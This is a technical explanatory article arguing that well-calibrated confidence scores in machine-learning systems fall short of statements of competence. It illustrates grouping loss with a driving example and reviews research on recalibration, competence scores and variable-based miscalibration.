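# Why calibrated confidence scores fall short as statements of machine competence

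## What a confidence score states and what a competence statement states

Most machine-learning systems that classify images, predict outcomes or answer questions can attach a confidence score to each output. The score is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the system's estimated probability that the output is correct. When a classifier labels a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" with a score of 0.8, it estimates an 80% chance that the label is right. Doctors, safety drivers and computer programs use these scores to decide whether to act on an output, check it again or pass the case to someone else.

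To be useful, confidence scores have to correspond to something observable. Weather forecasters ran into this problem first, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day. But anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days that get such a forecast. A forecaster who passes this check is calibrated, and the same applies to a machine-learning system. Glenn Brier published a way of scoring probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers still use it on neural networks.

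A confidence score applies to a single output of a system, whereas a competence statement describes the system itself. The statement sets out the conditions in which the system performs well enough, the versions of the task it can handle, and the regions where it fails more often than its user can accept. Operators need this information to decide whether and where to use the system, and how much freedom to give it. DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Defense Department, sought something similar when it announced a programme on machines that could tell their human partners in which conditions they do well. A well-calibrated score is not a competence statement, for reasons that depend on what calibration means, what it guarantees and to whom.

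### Scores, and what makes them calibrated

A neural network classifier computes one number (a logit) for each possible label, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the confidence score. For language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces, the confidence it states when a user asks, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on its text probabilities and badly calibrated on its stated confidence, or the reverse, so a claim that a language model is calibrated is incomplete without the source of confidence.

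Formally, a system is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

When confidence scores are calibrated, nine in ten of the predictions with score 0.9 are right. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this version of calibration confidence calibration, because it concerns only the label that the system ranks highest and not the probabilities it gives the other labels.

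Calibration is a property of a population of predictions. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always gives a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are right.

Some writers use a much stronger definition of calibration. In his lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich calls a classifier well calibrated if its probability for an input equals the true probability for that input. He concedes that nobody can measure this unless the data contain many examples identical to the input. Otherwise, one has to borrow other data points, either inputs that resemble it or inputs that received a similar score. The usual definition pools inputs by score, so it groups everything that got a 0.9, whatever the pictures show. Most of what a calibrated score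 can fail to tell an operator follows from this pooling.

### A driving system that reports "path clear"

Suppose a driving system labels 1,000 camera images of the road ahead "path clear", each with a score of 0.9. It is right on 900 of them, so the score is calibrated. Of the 1,000 images, 800 were taken in daylight and 200 in darkness. Stopping the car carries a penalty of 1, in arbitrary units. Driving on carries no penalty if the path is clear and a penalty of 5 if it is not.

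| Condition | Images | "Path clear" is right | Accuracy | Average cost of driving on | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 800 | 780 | 97.5% | 0.125 | 1 |
| Darkness | 200 | 120 | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the score multiplies a 10% chance of error by a loss of 5 and gets 0.5. This is less than the loss of 1 for stopping, so they drive on. With the whole table, they would drive on by day but stop at night.

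### How researchers measure calibration

In real data, few predictions share exactly the same score. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average score, with one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated system gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

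The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total. Take a system that gives 1,000 predictions a score of 0.9 and gets 900 right, and gives another 1,000 a score of 0.7 and gets 600 right. The gaps are 0 and 0.1, each bin holds half of the predictions, and the ECE is 0.05.

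The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (s − y)², where s is the confidence score and y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For the 1,000 "path clear" images, the 900 correct predictions contribute 0.01 each and the 100 wrong ones 0.81 each, so the average is 0.09. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true frequencies.

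Dietterich splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the squared gap between score and accuracy, averaged over the bins. ECE uses the absolute gap instead, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) treats the squared and absolute versions as members of one family that differ only in the choice of distance. The refinement part is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), averaged over the bins. It shrinks as the scores get better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the accuracy in each bin then moves toward 0 or 1. For the "path clear" images the calibration part is 0 and the refinement part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the whole Brier score is refinement. Some of that 0.09 comes from images that share a score but have different true chances of being right, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) defines this component as the grouping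 loss.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still do poorly on refinement. Dietterich gives the example of a "well-calibrated but useless" classifier. On data where 70% of examples belong to class 1, it always predicts class 1 with a score of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero, but its refinement part is 0.21.

### What the expected calibration error leaves out

Most authors report ECE, which has the weaknesses of any average. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a report on a medical model for images and text, notes that the absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a system overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones can get the same ECE as one overconfident throughout. It therefore also reports the gap in the worst bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, a choice that few papers justify.

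*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long answers to scientific questions, finds that ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy when nearly all the scores fall in a narrow range. If that range is near the system's average accuracy, ECE is low even though the scores don't help anyone choose which answers to trust. For example, the "path clear" images all have the same score, 0.9, which equals the average accuracy, so their ECE is exactly zero.

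In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) criticize ECE for treating a gap of 0.05 the same at every score. If a score of 0.55 is too high by 0.05, the error rate is 50% when the user expected 45%. If a score of 0.95 is too high by the same amount, the error rate is 10% when the user expected 5%, which is twice as many errors. They propose weighting each error by 1/(1 − s), the inverse of the error rate implied by the score, and averaging over all predictions. They call this average the calibrated size ratio. It is 1 under perfect calibration and rises above 1 when confident predictions are wrong too often.

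They then prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong prediction, one can choose scores that make ECE smaller than 1/N and the size ratio as large as one likes. For example, if a system gets 999 of 1,000 predictions right and gives each a score of 0.99999, its ECE is just under 0.001, which would usually be considered excellent. But the single error has a weight of 100,000, and the size ratio is 100, because a score of 0.99999 implies about one error in 100,000 predictions and the system made one in 1,000.

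There is some evidence that this happens outside constructed cases. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on fifteen datasets and counted how often the size ratio exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation. It did so on 6 datasets with raw scores, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling are standard ways of correcting scores after training. One standard deviation is a low threshold, which under a normal approximation about 16% of perfectly calibrated systems would cross by chance, or two to three datasets in fifteen. The Platt scaling count is therefore no evidence of a problem, and the raw-score count is weak evidence. The isotonic regression result is much harder to dismiss, because the ratio exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations on 10 of the 15 datasets.

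Many users of language models do not have even a flawed measure of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report contained dozens of capability and safety results, but they found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

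### Correcting the scores after training

An engineer can correct a miscalibrated system without retraining it, usually by setting aside some labelled data, the calibration set, and fitting a function that turns each raw score into a corrected one. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of such methods, explains that these functions are nearly always simple because the calibration set is much smaller than the training set, and a flexible function would overfit the smaller set. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Temperature scaling divides all the logits of a neural network by a single number, which lowers every top score if the number is above 1. Isotonic regression picks the non-decreasing function with the best Brier score on the calibration set.

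More flexible calibration methods need more data. In the experiments that Dietterich reviews, Platt scaling needs a calibration set of about 500 examples and isotonic regression needs several thousand. Isotonic regression also caused the problem in the fifteen datasets above. If the top range of scores in the calibration set happens to contain only correct predictions, the method assigns that range a score of exactly 1, which implies that mistakes there are impossible, so a single later mistake in that range contradicts the score.

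Recalibration corrects the scores but, at best, leaves the sorting unchanged. *CalArena* states that the refinement error stays the same if the correcting function is one-to-one, meaning that different raw scores stay different. When a function merges scores, the sorting can get worse, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods can improve calibration measures while degrading refinement. Suppose that the driving system had originally given all 1,000 "path clear" images a score of 0.97, and that an engineer corrected this to 0.9. The correction is right and worth making, but it gives the night images the same 0.9 as the daylight images. Any function of the score alone would have to treat them alike, because their raw scores were identical.

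### What calibration guarantees

A short argument about decisions makes a strong case for calibration. If the scores are calibrated, a fraction s of the images with score s really show a clear path, so driving on has an average loss of 5 × (1 − s) and stopping has a loss of 1. A driver who knows only the score cannot tell these images apart, so the best choice is the action with the lower average loss for the whole group. Driving on has the lower loss when s is above 0.8. The same reasoning applies to every value of s, so the rule "drive on above 0.8" has the lowest average loss among all rules that use only the score.

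*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as two guarantees for anyone who acts on calibrated predictions, whatever losses they face. "No surprises" means that their average loss equals the average loss they computed from the scores beforehand. "No regrets" means that no other rule based on the scores would have given them a lower average loss. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) expresses the second guarantee as a recommendation to act as though calibrated predictions were correct, because that is the best policy. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who relies on them alone, whatever their losses, could have gained by consistently swapping one action for another.

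A major advantage of this guarantee is that the system's builder need not know the losses a user assigns to different outcomes. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that sells one diagnostic model to many hospitals, which have different treatments and different views of how bad a missed diagnosis is. Each hospital can apply its own losses to the same calibrated scores. Likewise, an operator who assigns a loss of 20 rather than 5 to driving into an obstacle gets a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.8 and stops on all 1,000 images, without asking the manufacturer for anything.

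The guarantee has several limits, the first being that perfect calibration does not exist in practice. Hu and Wu proposed in 2024 to measure the harm from miscalibration directly, as the largest average gain that any decision maker with bounded losses could make by reinterpreting the scores. Gopalan and colleagues report that this quantity is at most a constant multiple of ECE. Their result supports the use of ECE and is compatible with *Beyond ECE*, though it seems to conflict with it, because the weight 1/(1 − s) has no upper bound. A low ECE does limit the harm to a user whose worst possible loss is modest, but it gives much less assurance to a user whom one confident mistake could ruin, as is often the case for operators of vehicles, weapons and hospital equipment. Nobody can estimate the exact ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions, so papers report a binned figure as a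 substitute.

Confidence calibration also covers only some decisions. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the two promises for problems in which a right answer costs 0, any wrong answer costs 1, and "I don't know" costs some amount in between. Dividing the driving costs by 5 puts the choice between driving and stopping into this form, with a cost of 0.2 for stopping. But the form requires every wrong answer to cost the same. If the system sometimes overlooks a cardboard box and sometimes a child, the score of 0.9 is not enough to work out the expected cost, because it doesn't indicate which of the two the system tends to miss. Zhao and colleagues say that answer-or-abstain problems make up "only … a tiny subset" of those that interest decision makers. Calibrating the full set of probabilities would cover all of them, but the data needed grows exponentially with the number of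 labels. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise that covers every user with a limited number of actions to choose from.

The guarantee still has the limits that matter most for competence. Zhao and colleagues warn that it holds on average over inputs drawn from the same population, not for individual decisions, and they note that it covers only rules that depend on the input through the score alone. The driving example shows both limits. The driver who goes by the score has an average loss of 0.5 per image, as computed. A driver who also looks at the sky, driving on by day and stopping at night, has an average loss of 0.125 on the 800 day images and 1 on the 200 night images, or 0.3 overall. This does not contradict the theorem, because "stop if it is dark" is not a rule based on the score.

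*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, treats a predictor as describing an imaginary world in which each image scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being "clear". The predictor is calibrated if an observer who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell this world from the real one. An observer who also sees the images could soon tell them apart, because the system is right on 90% of night images in the imaginary world and 60% in the real one. Gopalan and colleagues omit the input from their notation, explaining that calibration measures, like loss functions, typically do not depend on it.

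### A score and a competence statement side by side

An engineer with the driving system's table of day and night results could write this competence statement: "With this camera, 'path clear' is right on 97.5% of images in daylight and 60% in darkness. The operator requires at least 80%, so the system is fit to drive on its own by day but not at night. Nobody has tested it in rain or snow." The operator requires 80% because driving on is worth the risk only if no more than one "clear" in five is wrong.

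| | Confidence score | Competence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Content in the example | "Path clear", 0.9 | Fit by day (97.5% right), unfit at night (60% right), untested in rain and snow |
| What it concerns | One prediction | The system in a class of situations |
| When the operator can have it | After the camera has taken the image | Before the journey |
| Conditions | Not mentioned | Named, together with those that nobody tested |
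| Performance standard | None; the user has to bring one | At least 80% right |

The line between one prediction and a class of situations is less sharp than the table makes it look. A probability for a single image gets its meaning from all the other images with the same score, so it also describes a class of cases. The two kinds of class differ in whether people can recognise them. An operator can tell day from night by looking out of the window, but nobody can look at a road and tell whether its image will get a 0.9. Someone deciding where to send the car cannot use a class whose members only the system can identify.

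Confidence scores also come too late for some decisions. A manager who has to decide at noon whether the cars should run after sunset has no night images yet, and so no scores. DARPA's *CAML* programme wanted competence information for decisions that are likewise made in advance, such as planning a mission and settling how much autonomy to grant.

A score of 0.9 doesn't indicate whether 0.9 is good enough, which lets each hospital in Zhao and colleagues' example apply its own costs. A competence statement that gives only a verdict, such as "fit by day", is useful to the operator whose costs were used to reach it but may mislead the next one. If a wrong "clear" costs 50 instead of 5, the required accuracy is 98%, and the system fails by day as well. A good statement therefore gives the measured figures next to the verdict. A score can also pick out individual cases, which a statement about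 conditions cannot. From the statement above, the operator can learn that the system gets about one daylight image in forty wrong, but not which one. A system with informative scores might flag many of these images as they come in.

### Competence as a score for a single input

In the technical literature, "competence" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Dietterich opens his lecture by demanding that every classifier have a model of its own competence, by which he means a function that takes one input and returns a number. If the number is above a threshold, the system answers. Otherwise it rejects the input and leaves it to somebody else. The simplest such function is the confidence score, but his list of threats to competence includes more than a confidence score usually reflects. An input may be ambiguous, it may lie in a region where training data was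 sparse or its labels unreliable, or it may belong to a category that was absent from training. He therefore considers anomaly detectors and other tools alongside calibrated probabilities. He sets aside changes in the data between training and use.

*Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (Rajendran and LeVine, 2019) defines this per-input sense exactly. The user chooses an error function that measures how bad a mistake is, an error tolerance δ, and a risk threshold ε. The system is competent on an input if the probability that its error there is below δ exceeds ε. Confidence is the special case in which every wrong label counts as an error of 1 and every right one as 0. Unlike a plain confidence score, the general version lets a user tolerate confusing a bicycle with a motorcycle but not a cyclist with an empty road.

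They estimate this probability with the ALICE score, which multiplies two factors. The first is the estimated probability that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data, based on the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and those of the training examples in each class. The second is the total probability that a separate calibrated classifier gives to the labels for which the system's output would be within the tolerance. For inputs unlike the training data, they set the chance of competence to zero, arguing that the training data could not show the system to be competent there and that wrongly predicting incompetence is the safer mistake.

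Rajendran and LeVine tested how well different scores rank inputs by competence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and then mixed in photographs of house numbers, for which the network had no right label. When house numbers made up 90% of the mix, ALICE scored 0.87 and the network's ordinary confidence scored 0.46. At 10%, the two scored 0.997 and 0.970. ALICE's advantage was also large for badly trained networks and almost vanished for well-trained ones. The tests covered only image classification on standard datasets, and Rajendran and LeVine leave other tasks to future work.

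ALICE is closer to a competence statement than a plain score is, because it includes a performance standard that the user sets through δ and ε. In other respects it remains a score. It can be computed only once the input is available, it applies to that input alone, and it does not identify any condition that an operator could look out for. It is also a probability, so its calibration has to be tested. Rajendran and LeVine check that, among inputs with an ALICE score of p, the network is competent on roughly a fraction p, and they find the score "relatively well-calibrated". Pooling unlike cases can in principle cause the same problems for a calibrated competence score as for a calibrated confidence score.

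### Can calibrated uncertainty convey competence?

Some researchers would not draw the distinction so firmly. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) define a system's domain of competence as the set of inputs it can handle, and hold that a system can convey the limits of this domain by expressing its uncertainty. They propose better calibration because current models often express too little uncertainty. On this view, a separate statement of competence would be largely redundant, because a system with good scores would give high ones inside its domain and low ones outside it, and the people monitoring it would know when to trust it and when to override it.

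This view has merit. If the driving system gave 0.975 to its daylight images and 0.6 to its night images, the driver would need no table, since the rule "drive on above 0.8" would stop the car at night. An engineer could also help the manager at noon by running the system on a few hundred old, unlabelled night images and averaging the scores. If the "no surprises" promise held for night images, the average would be close to 0.6, and the engineer would have the central figure of a competence statement without checking any images by hand.

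But calibration as defined above does not make a system behave like this. Scores of 0.975 by day and 0.6 at night are calibrated, and so is a score of 0.9 for everything. An engineer who averaged the actual system's scores over its night images would get 0.9 and conclude that it was fit to drive in the dark. Hendrycks and colleagues need calibration within each condition that the operator cares about, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration overall. They may well have had something like it in mind, since they suggest that future systems could give probabilities with contingencies, such as one probability for an event if another event occurs and a different probability if it does not. "Right with probability 0.975 if it is light and 0.6 if it is dark" has this form and is a small competence statement.

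Hendrycks and colleagues say that the greater challenge is calibration on data unlike the training data. The driving example suggests that problems can arise even on familiar data, because its night images make up a fifth of the images on which the score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated.

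## How errors in different conditions cancel inside one score

Calibration pools all the images that share a score, which lets the driving system's errors by day and at night offset each other. When the system's score is 0.9, it is right 97.5% of the time in daylight and 60% of the time in darkness, so the score is 0.075 too low by day and 0.3 too high at night. Of the images with this score, 80% are daylight images and 20% are night images, and the two errors cancel exactly (0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

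*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them have it. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and 20% of the other half do, 0.6 is the wrong probability for every person in the group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that even well-regarded works get this wrong. Some define calibrated scores as the true probabilities for individuals, and others define calibration correctly but then assume that the scores are close to those probabilities.

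### Three parts of the expected loss

For each input, let Q be the true chance that the system's output is right, given everything in the input. Let S be the score, and let C be the average of Q over all inputs with that score. A system is calibrated when S equals C. Whether C is close to Q is another matter, and calibration does not settle it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015:

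expected loss = E[d(S, C)] + E[d(C, Q)] + E[d(Q, Y)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and d measures the distance between two probabilities. For the Brier score, d is the squared difference. The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from pooling unlike inputs. The third is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if somebody knew Q for every input. For the driving system the three terms are:

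| Part of the loss | Daylight (80% of images) | Darkness (20% of images) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping | 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0045 | 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018 | 0.0225 |
| Irreducible | 0.8 × 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0195 | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048 | 0.0675 |
| All | 0.024 | 0.066 | 0.09 |

The total is the Brier score of 0.09 calculated earlier. A quarter of it is grouping loss, which better scores could remove. Night images make up a fifth of the pool but four fifths of the grouping loss, because squaring gives more weight to large errors.

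The table assumes that the model has the same 97.5% chance of being right on every daylight image. If it is less accurate on images taken facing a low sun, some of the loss in the third row belongs in the second. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for any division of the inputs into regions, the spread in accuracy between regions gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, and variation within regions adds to that loss.

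### When grouping loss changes a decision

Stopping in the dark cuts the driver's average cost from 0.5 to 0.3 per image, so pooling day and night raises this driver's average cost by 0.2. The loss from the same scores varies with the driver's costs. If driving into a blocked path costs 2 instead of 5, driving on is worthwhile whenever the probability that the path is clear is above 0.5. That is true both by day and at night, so knowing the time of day as well as the score doesn't help.

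If driving into a blocked path carries a penalty of 20, a driver who relies on the pooled score stops on every image, for a penalty of 1 each time. A driver who knows the accuracy in each condition would drive on by day, for an average penalty of 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, and stop at night, for an overall average of 0.6. The pooled score leads to no accidents here, but it keeps the car stopped in conditions it could handle.

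Grouping loss matters to a decision only when inputs with the same score have true probabilities on both sides of the user's threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier whose scores are calibrated and whose accuracy is the best possible, yet whose scores differ from the true probability on every input. Its accuracy doesn't suffer because each score is on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability. With a different threshold, the two could fall on opposite sides and lead the user to the wrong decision, and a manufacturer who sells to many users doesn't know all their thresholds.

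### The forecaster that always reports its average

Dietterich's "well-calibrated but useless" classifier always gives the same score. Anyone can turn a working system into such a classifier by measuring its overall accuracy once and replacing every score with that number. The new scores are calibrated overall, however unevenly the errors are spread across conditions.

The driving system is a forecaster of this kind. Its grouping loss equals the variance of Q across inputs, the maximum for any calibrated score. A system that reports 0.975 by day and 0.6 at night, by contrast, has no grouping loss between the two conditions. Both systems have an expected calibration error of zero, but an operator can learn where the system works only from the second one's scores.

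The Brier score does distinguish the two systems, at 0.09 against 0.0675, but this helps only someone who has both to compare. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a classifier with nearly perfect probabilities on a hard problem or from one with poor probabilities on an easy problem, so an operator with only one system cannot tell from its Brier score which kind it is.

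### Competence without calibration

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, separate calibration from competence. They start from philosophical accounts of trust in which A trusts B to do X, and ask what makes a predictive model (B) fit to do a decision task (X). They define this with utility functions, which assign a value to each possible outcome of a decision. For each utility function, the user picks the best threshold on the model's score and acts on every input above it. The model is competent if no other model would give higher expected utility under any of the utility functions considered.

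They prove that a model is competent in this sense if it ranks inputs properly, that is, if it gives higher scores to inputs with higher true probabilities and equal scores to inputs with equal ones. The size of the scores doesn't matter. Suppose the driving system gave 0.6 by day and 0.3 at night. Both scores are far too low, but a driver who sets the threshold at 0.5 drives by day and stops at night, with an average loss of 0.3 per image, the lowest possible for the two conditions. The constant score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on it brings the average loss below 0.5. Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of competence.

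Vashistha and Farahi illustrate the result by simulating 400 datasets of 15,000 cases each and comparing three classifiers. The first used the true probabilities, the second ranked the cases properly but was miscalibrated, and the third was calibrated but ranked them badly. The second reached about the same maximum utility as the first, and the third was consistently lower. Because they designed the third classifier to do badly, the simulation shows that a calibrated classifier can be incompetent, but not how often this happens.

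They also tested real models that predict which households in the 2019 American Housing Survey own their homes. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.797 against 0.788). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression had better accuracy and a better Brier score. With each model at its best threshold, the random forest had higher utility (0.744 against 0.739). The stated uncertainty on each figure is 0.004, so this only slightly supports choosing models by AUC.

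Calibration is unnecessary here only because, under the definition, every user has the best threshold. Finding that threshold takes labelled outcomes. A driver who received scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and knew only the costs would compute a threshold of 0.8 and always stop. With calibrated scores, users can compute the best threshold from the costs without labelled outcomes, which is the main practical benefit of the decision guarantee.

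This notion of competence is also narrower than a competence statement. It means the highest utility on one distribution of data, without specified conditions or a performance standard. If no system could do better than 60% with that camera at night, a system that reached 60% would be competent, even though the operator requires 80%. Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge that their theorems cover only binary decisions that can be made with a threshold, that the definition does not apply where users need an unbiased estimate of risk, and that a claim of competence is hard to test because nobody knows the AUC of the best possible model. When a model ranks correctly within each of two groups but not between them, they would generally call it competent only if somebody knows or learns the groups.

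*I-trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2025) covers tasks that their first paper excluded. In these tasks, people use a model's probabilities to infer something about a population, such as the average age of homeowners when nobody has recorded who owns a home. In an experiment on the housing data, one model beat another on accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error but gave a biased estimate of that average age, while the other model's estimate was unbiased.

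For inference about a population, Vashistha and Farahi require local calibration, a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Among cases with the same score and the same relevant features, such as age and race, the share of positive cases must equal the score. Choosing a threshold, the task considered in the other paper, doesn't require calibration. Vashistha and Farahi add that a model competent for one inference task may be incompetent for another, because each task has its own relevant features.

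One test of local calibration uses the residuals, the differences between outcomes and scores. It multiplies the residuals of each pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores and features. If errors cancel across groups but not within them, similar cases have residuals of the same sign, and the weighted products add up to a positive number. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, a random forest that predicted reoffending failed the test for age, gender and race. Four standard recalibration methods reduced the errors, but the model still failed after each of them.

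The test's result depends on the sample size as well as the size of the error. In a comparison of training methods, the test rejected local calibration for every model trained on about 49,000 housing records, where the estimated error was at most 0.0006. It did not reject local calibration for models trained on data from 918 heart patients, where the estimated error was about 0.003. A rejection means there is enough data to detect an error, which may be small.

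### Grouping loss in trained models

Nobody can observe Q for a real photograph, because the photograph occurs once and has one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate the lower bound on the grouping loss. They collect inputs with similar scores and use a decision tree to divide them into regions based on the network's internal representation of each input. They draw the regions using half of the data and measure the accuracy in each using the other half. Suppose images scored 0.7 split into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8. The grouping loss at that score is then at least 0.1² = 0.01. They also subtract the random spread between small samples and the spread created by putting slightly different scores in one bin, which would both inflate the estimate.

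Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. ConvNeXt had more grouping loss than calibration loss. Recalibration did not change the grouping loss. Afterward, ConvNeXt was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. After looking at the images, they suggest that the groups reflect how realistic a picture is or what kind of rendition it is.

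Image classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its training data and no evidence of any on the five it was trained on. This is encouraging for systems used only on familiar data, but a lower bound near zero does not prove that grouping loss is absent, because the tree may have missed the regions where it occurs.

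Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in large language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They used a knowledge base to build about 10,000 questions on each of three topics, which were birth dates, company founders and composers of songs. They mainly measured confidence with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the model the same question several times and lowers the score when the answers contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the scores on birth dates were close to calibrated over about 5,000 people. When they split the people by nationality, the scores were satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

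Recalibration can leave this kind of error in place or make it worse. On the composer questions, isotonic regression cut LLaMA-7B's calibration loss from 25.56 to 0.16 (in hundredths), but the estimated grouping loss rose from 4.67 to 8.83, about a quarter of the remaining Brier score. For Mistral-7B, the calibration loss fell from 3.84 to 0.18 and the grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Some increase is expected because isotonic regression merges scores that used to be different.

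Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate correction in each of eight regions found by a decision tree. For LLaMA-7B on composers, this lowered the grouping loss to 0.93 and the Brier score from 33.94 to 27.06. The Brier score improved much less in several other cases, and the method had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue.

Their results also show a weakness of grouping loss. On birth dates, Mistral-7B's estimated grouping loss was only 0.21 hundredths before recalibration, even though its scores for Indian and Chinese people were poor. Grouping loss is an average over all inputs, and the estimate is a lower bound, so a small group with very bad scores may barely raise it.

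### Calibration along a named variable

An operator who already suspects a particular condition can check it directly. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compare the average score with the accuracy at each value v of a variable such as age:

VCE(v) = |accuracy at v − average score at v|

Kelly and Smyth call the average of this gap over the population the variable-based calibration error, or VECE. For the driving system, the gap is 0.075 by day and 0.3 at night, so the VECE for time of day is 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12, while the ordinary calibration error is zero. They prove that the VECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier can be as high as 0.25 with two labels and approach 0.5 with many.

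One example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease. After Platt scaling, its expected calibration error was 0.74% on 15,000 test patients, but its variable-based calibration error (VECE) for age was 2.04%. The scores were too low for younger patients, by five percentage points or more in places, and too high for older ones. A doctor could act on this pattern, because the patient's age is known before the network runs.

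A larger gap appeared in a network that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Even after recalibration, the average gap by age was 9.59 percentage points, and the gap at the worst age was about 23 points. Before recalibration, VECE and the ordinary calibration error were both 20.67%. Kelly and Smyth prove that the two measures agree when a system is overconfident throughout or underconfident throughout, because there are no opposite errors to cancel. They can differ when scores are too high in some places and too low in others, which tends to be the case after recalibration.

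The test patients and census records came from the same datasets as the training cases, so errors can cancel on familiar data too, despite the reassuring results on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But Kelly and Smyth's method detects miscalibration only across the variables someone chooses to examine. It also cannot replace the usual check, because a classifier with a VECE of zero can still be badly calibrated by score.

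### The miscalibration field

What if nobody knows which variable to check? Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find the regions from the predictions and outcomes alone. They define a miscalibration field, which assigns to every input x the average error of the score there:

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

Here f(X) is the score. A negative δ means overconfidence and a positive δ means underconfidence. For the driving system, δ is +0.075 for daylight images and −0.3 for night images, and its average over all images is zero.

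A single prediction gives almost no information about δ. A daylight image scored 0.9 has a residual of +0.1 if the path was clear and −0.9 if it wasn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore average the residuals of similar inputs, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Deciding which inputs count as similar is difficult, and if each neighbourhood mixes day and night images, the residuals cancel again.

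A small neural network learns the measure of similarity by arranging the inputs so that the average residual in each neighbourhood is as far from zero as possible, in either direction. Without a penalty on neighbourhoods that are too thin, the network would isolate every input, because a neighbourhood of one has an average residual far from zero whatever the system's true error. The remaining settings are the ones that give the lowest Brier score when the estimated field is used to correct the scores on separate data.

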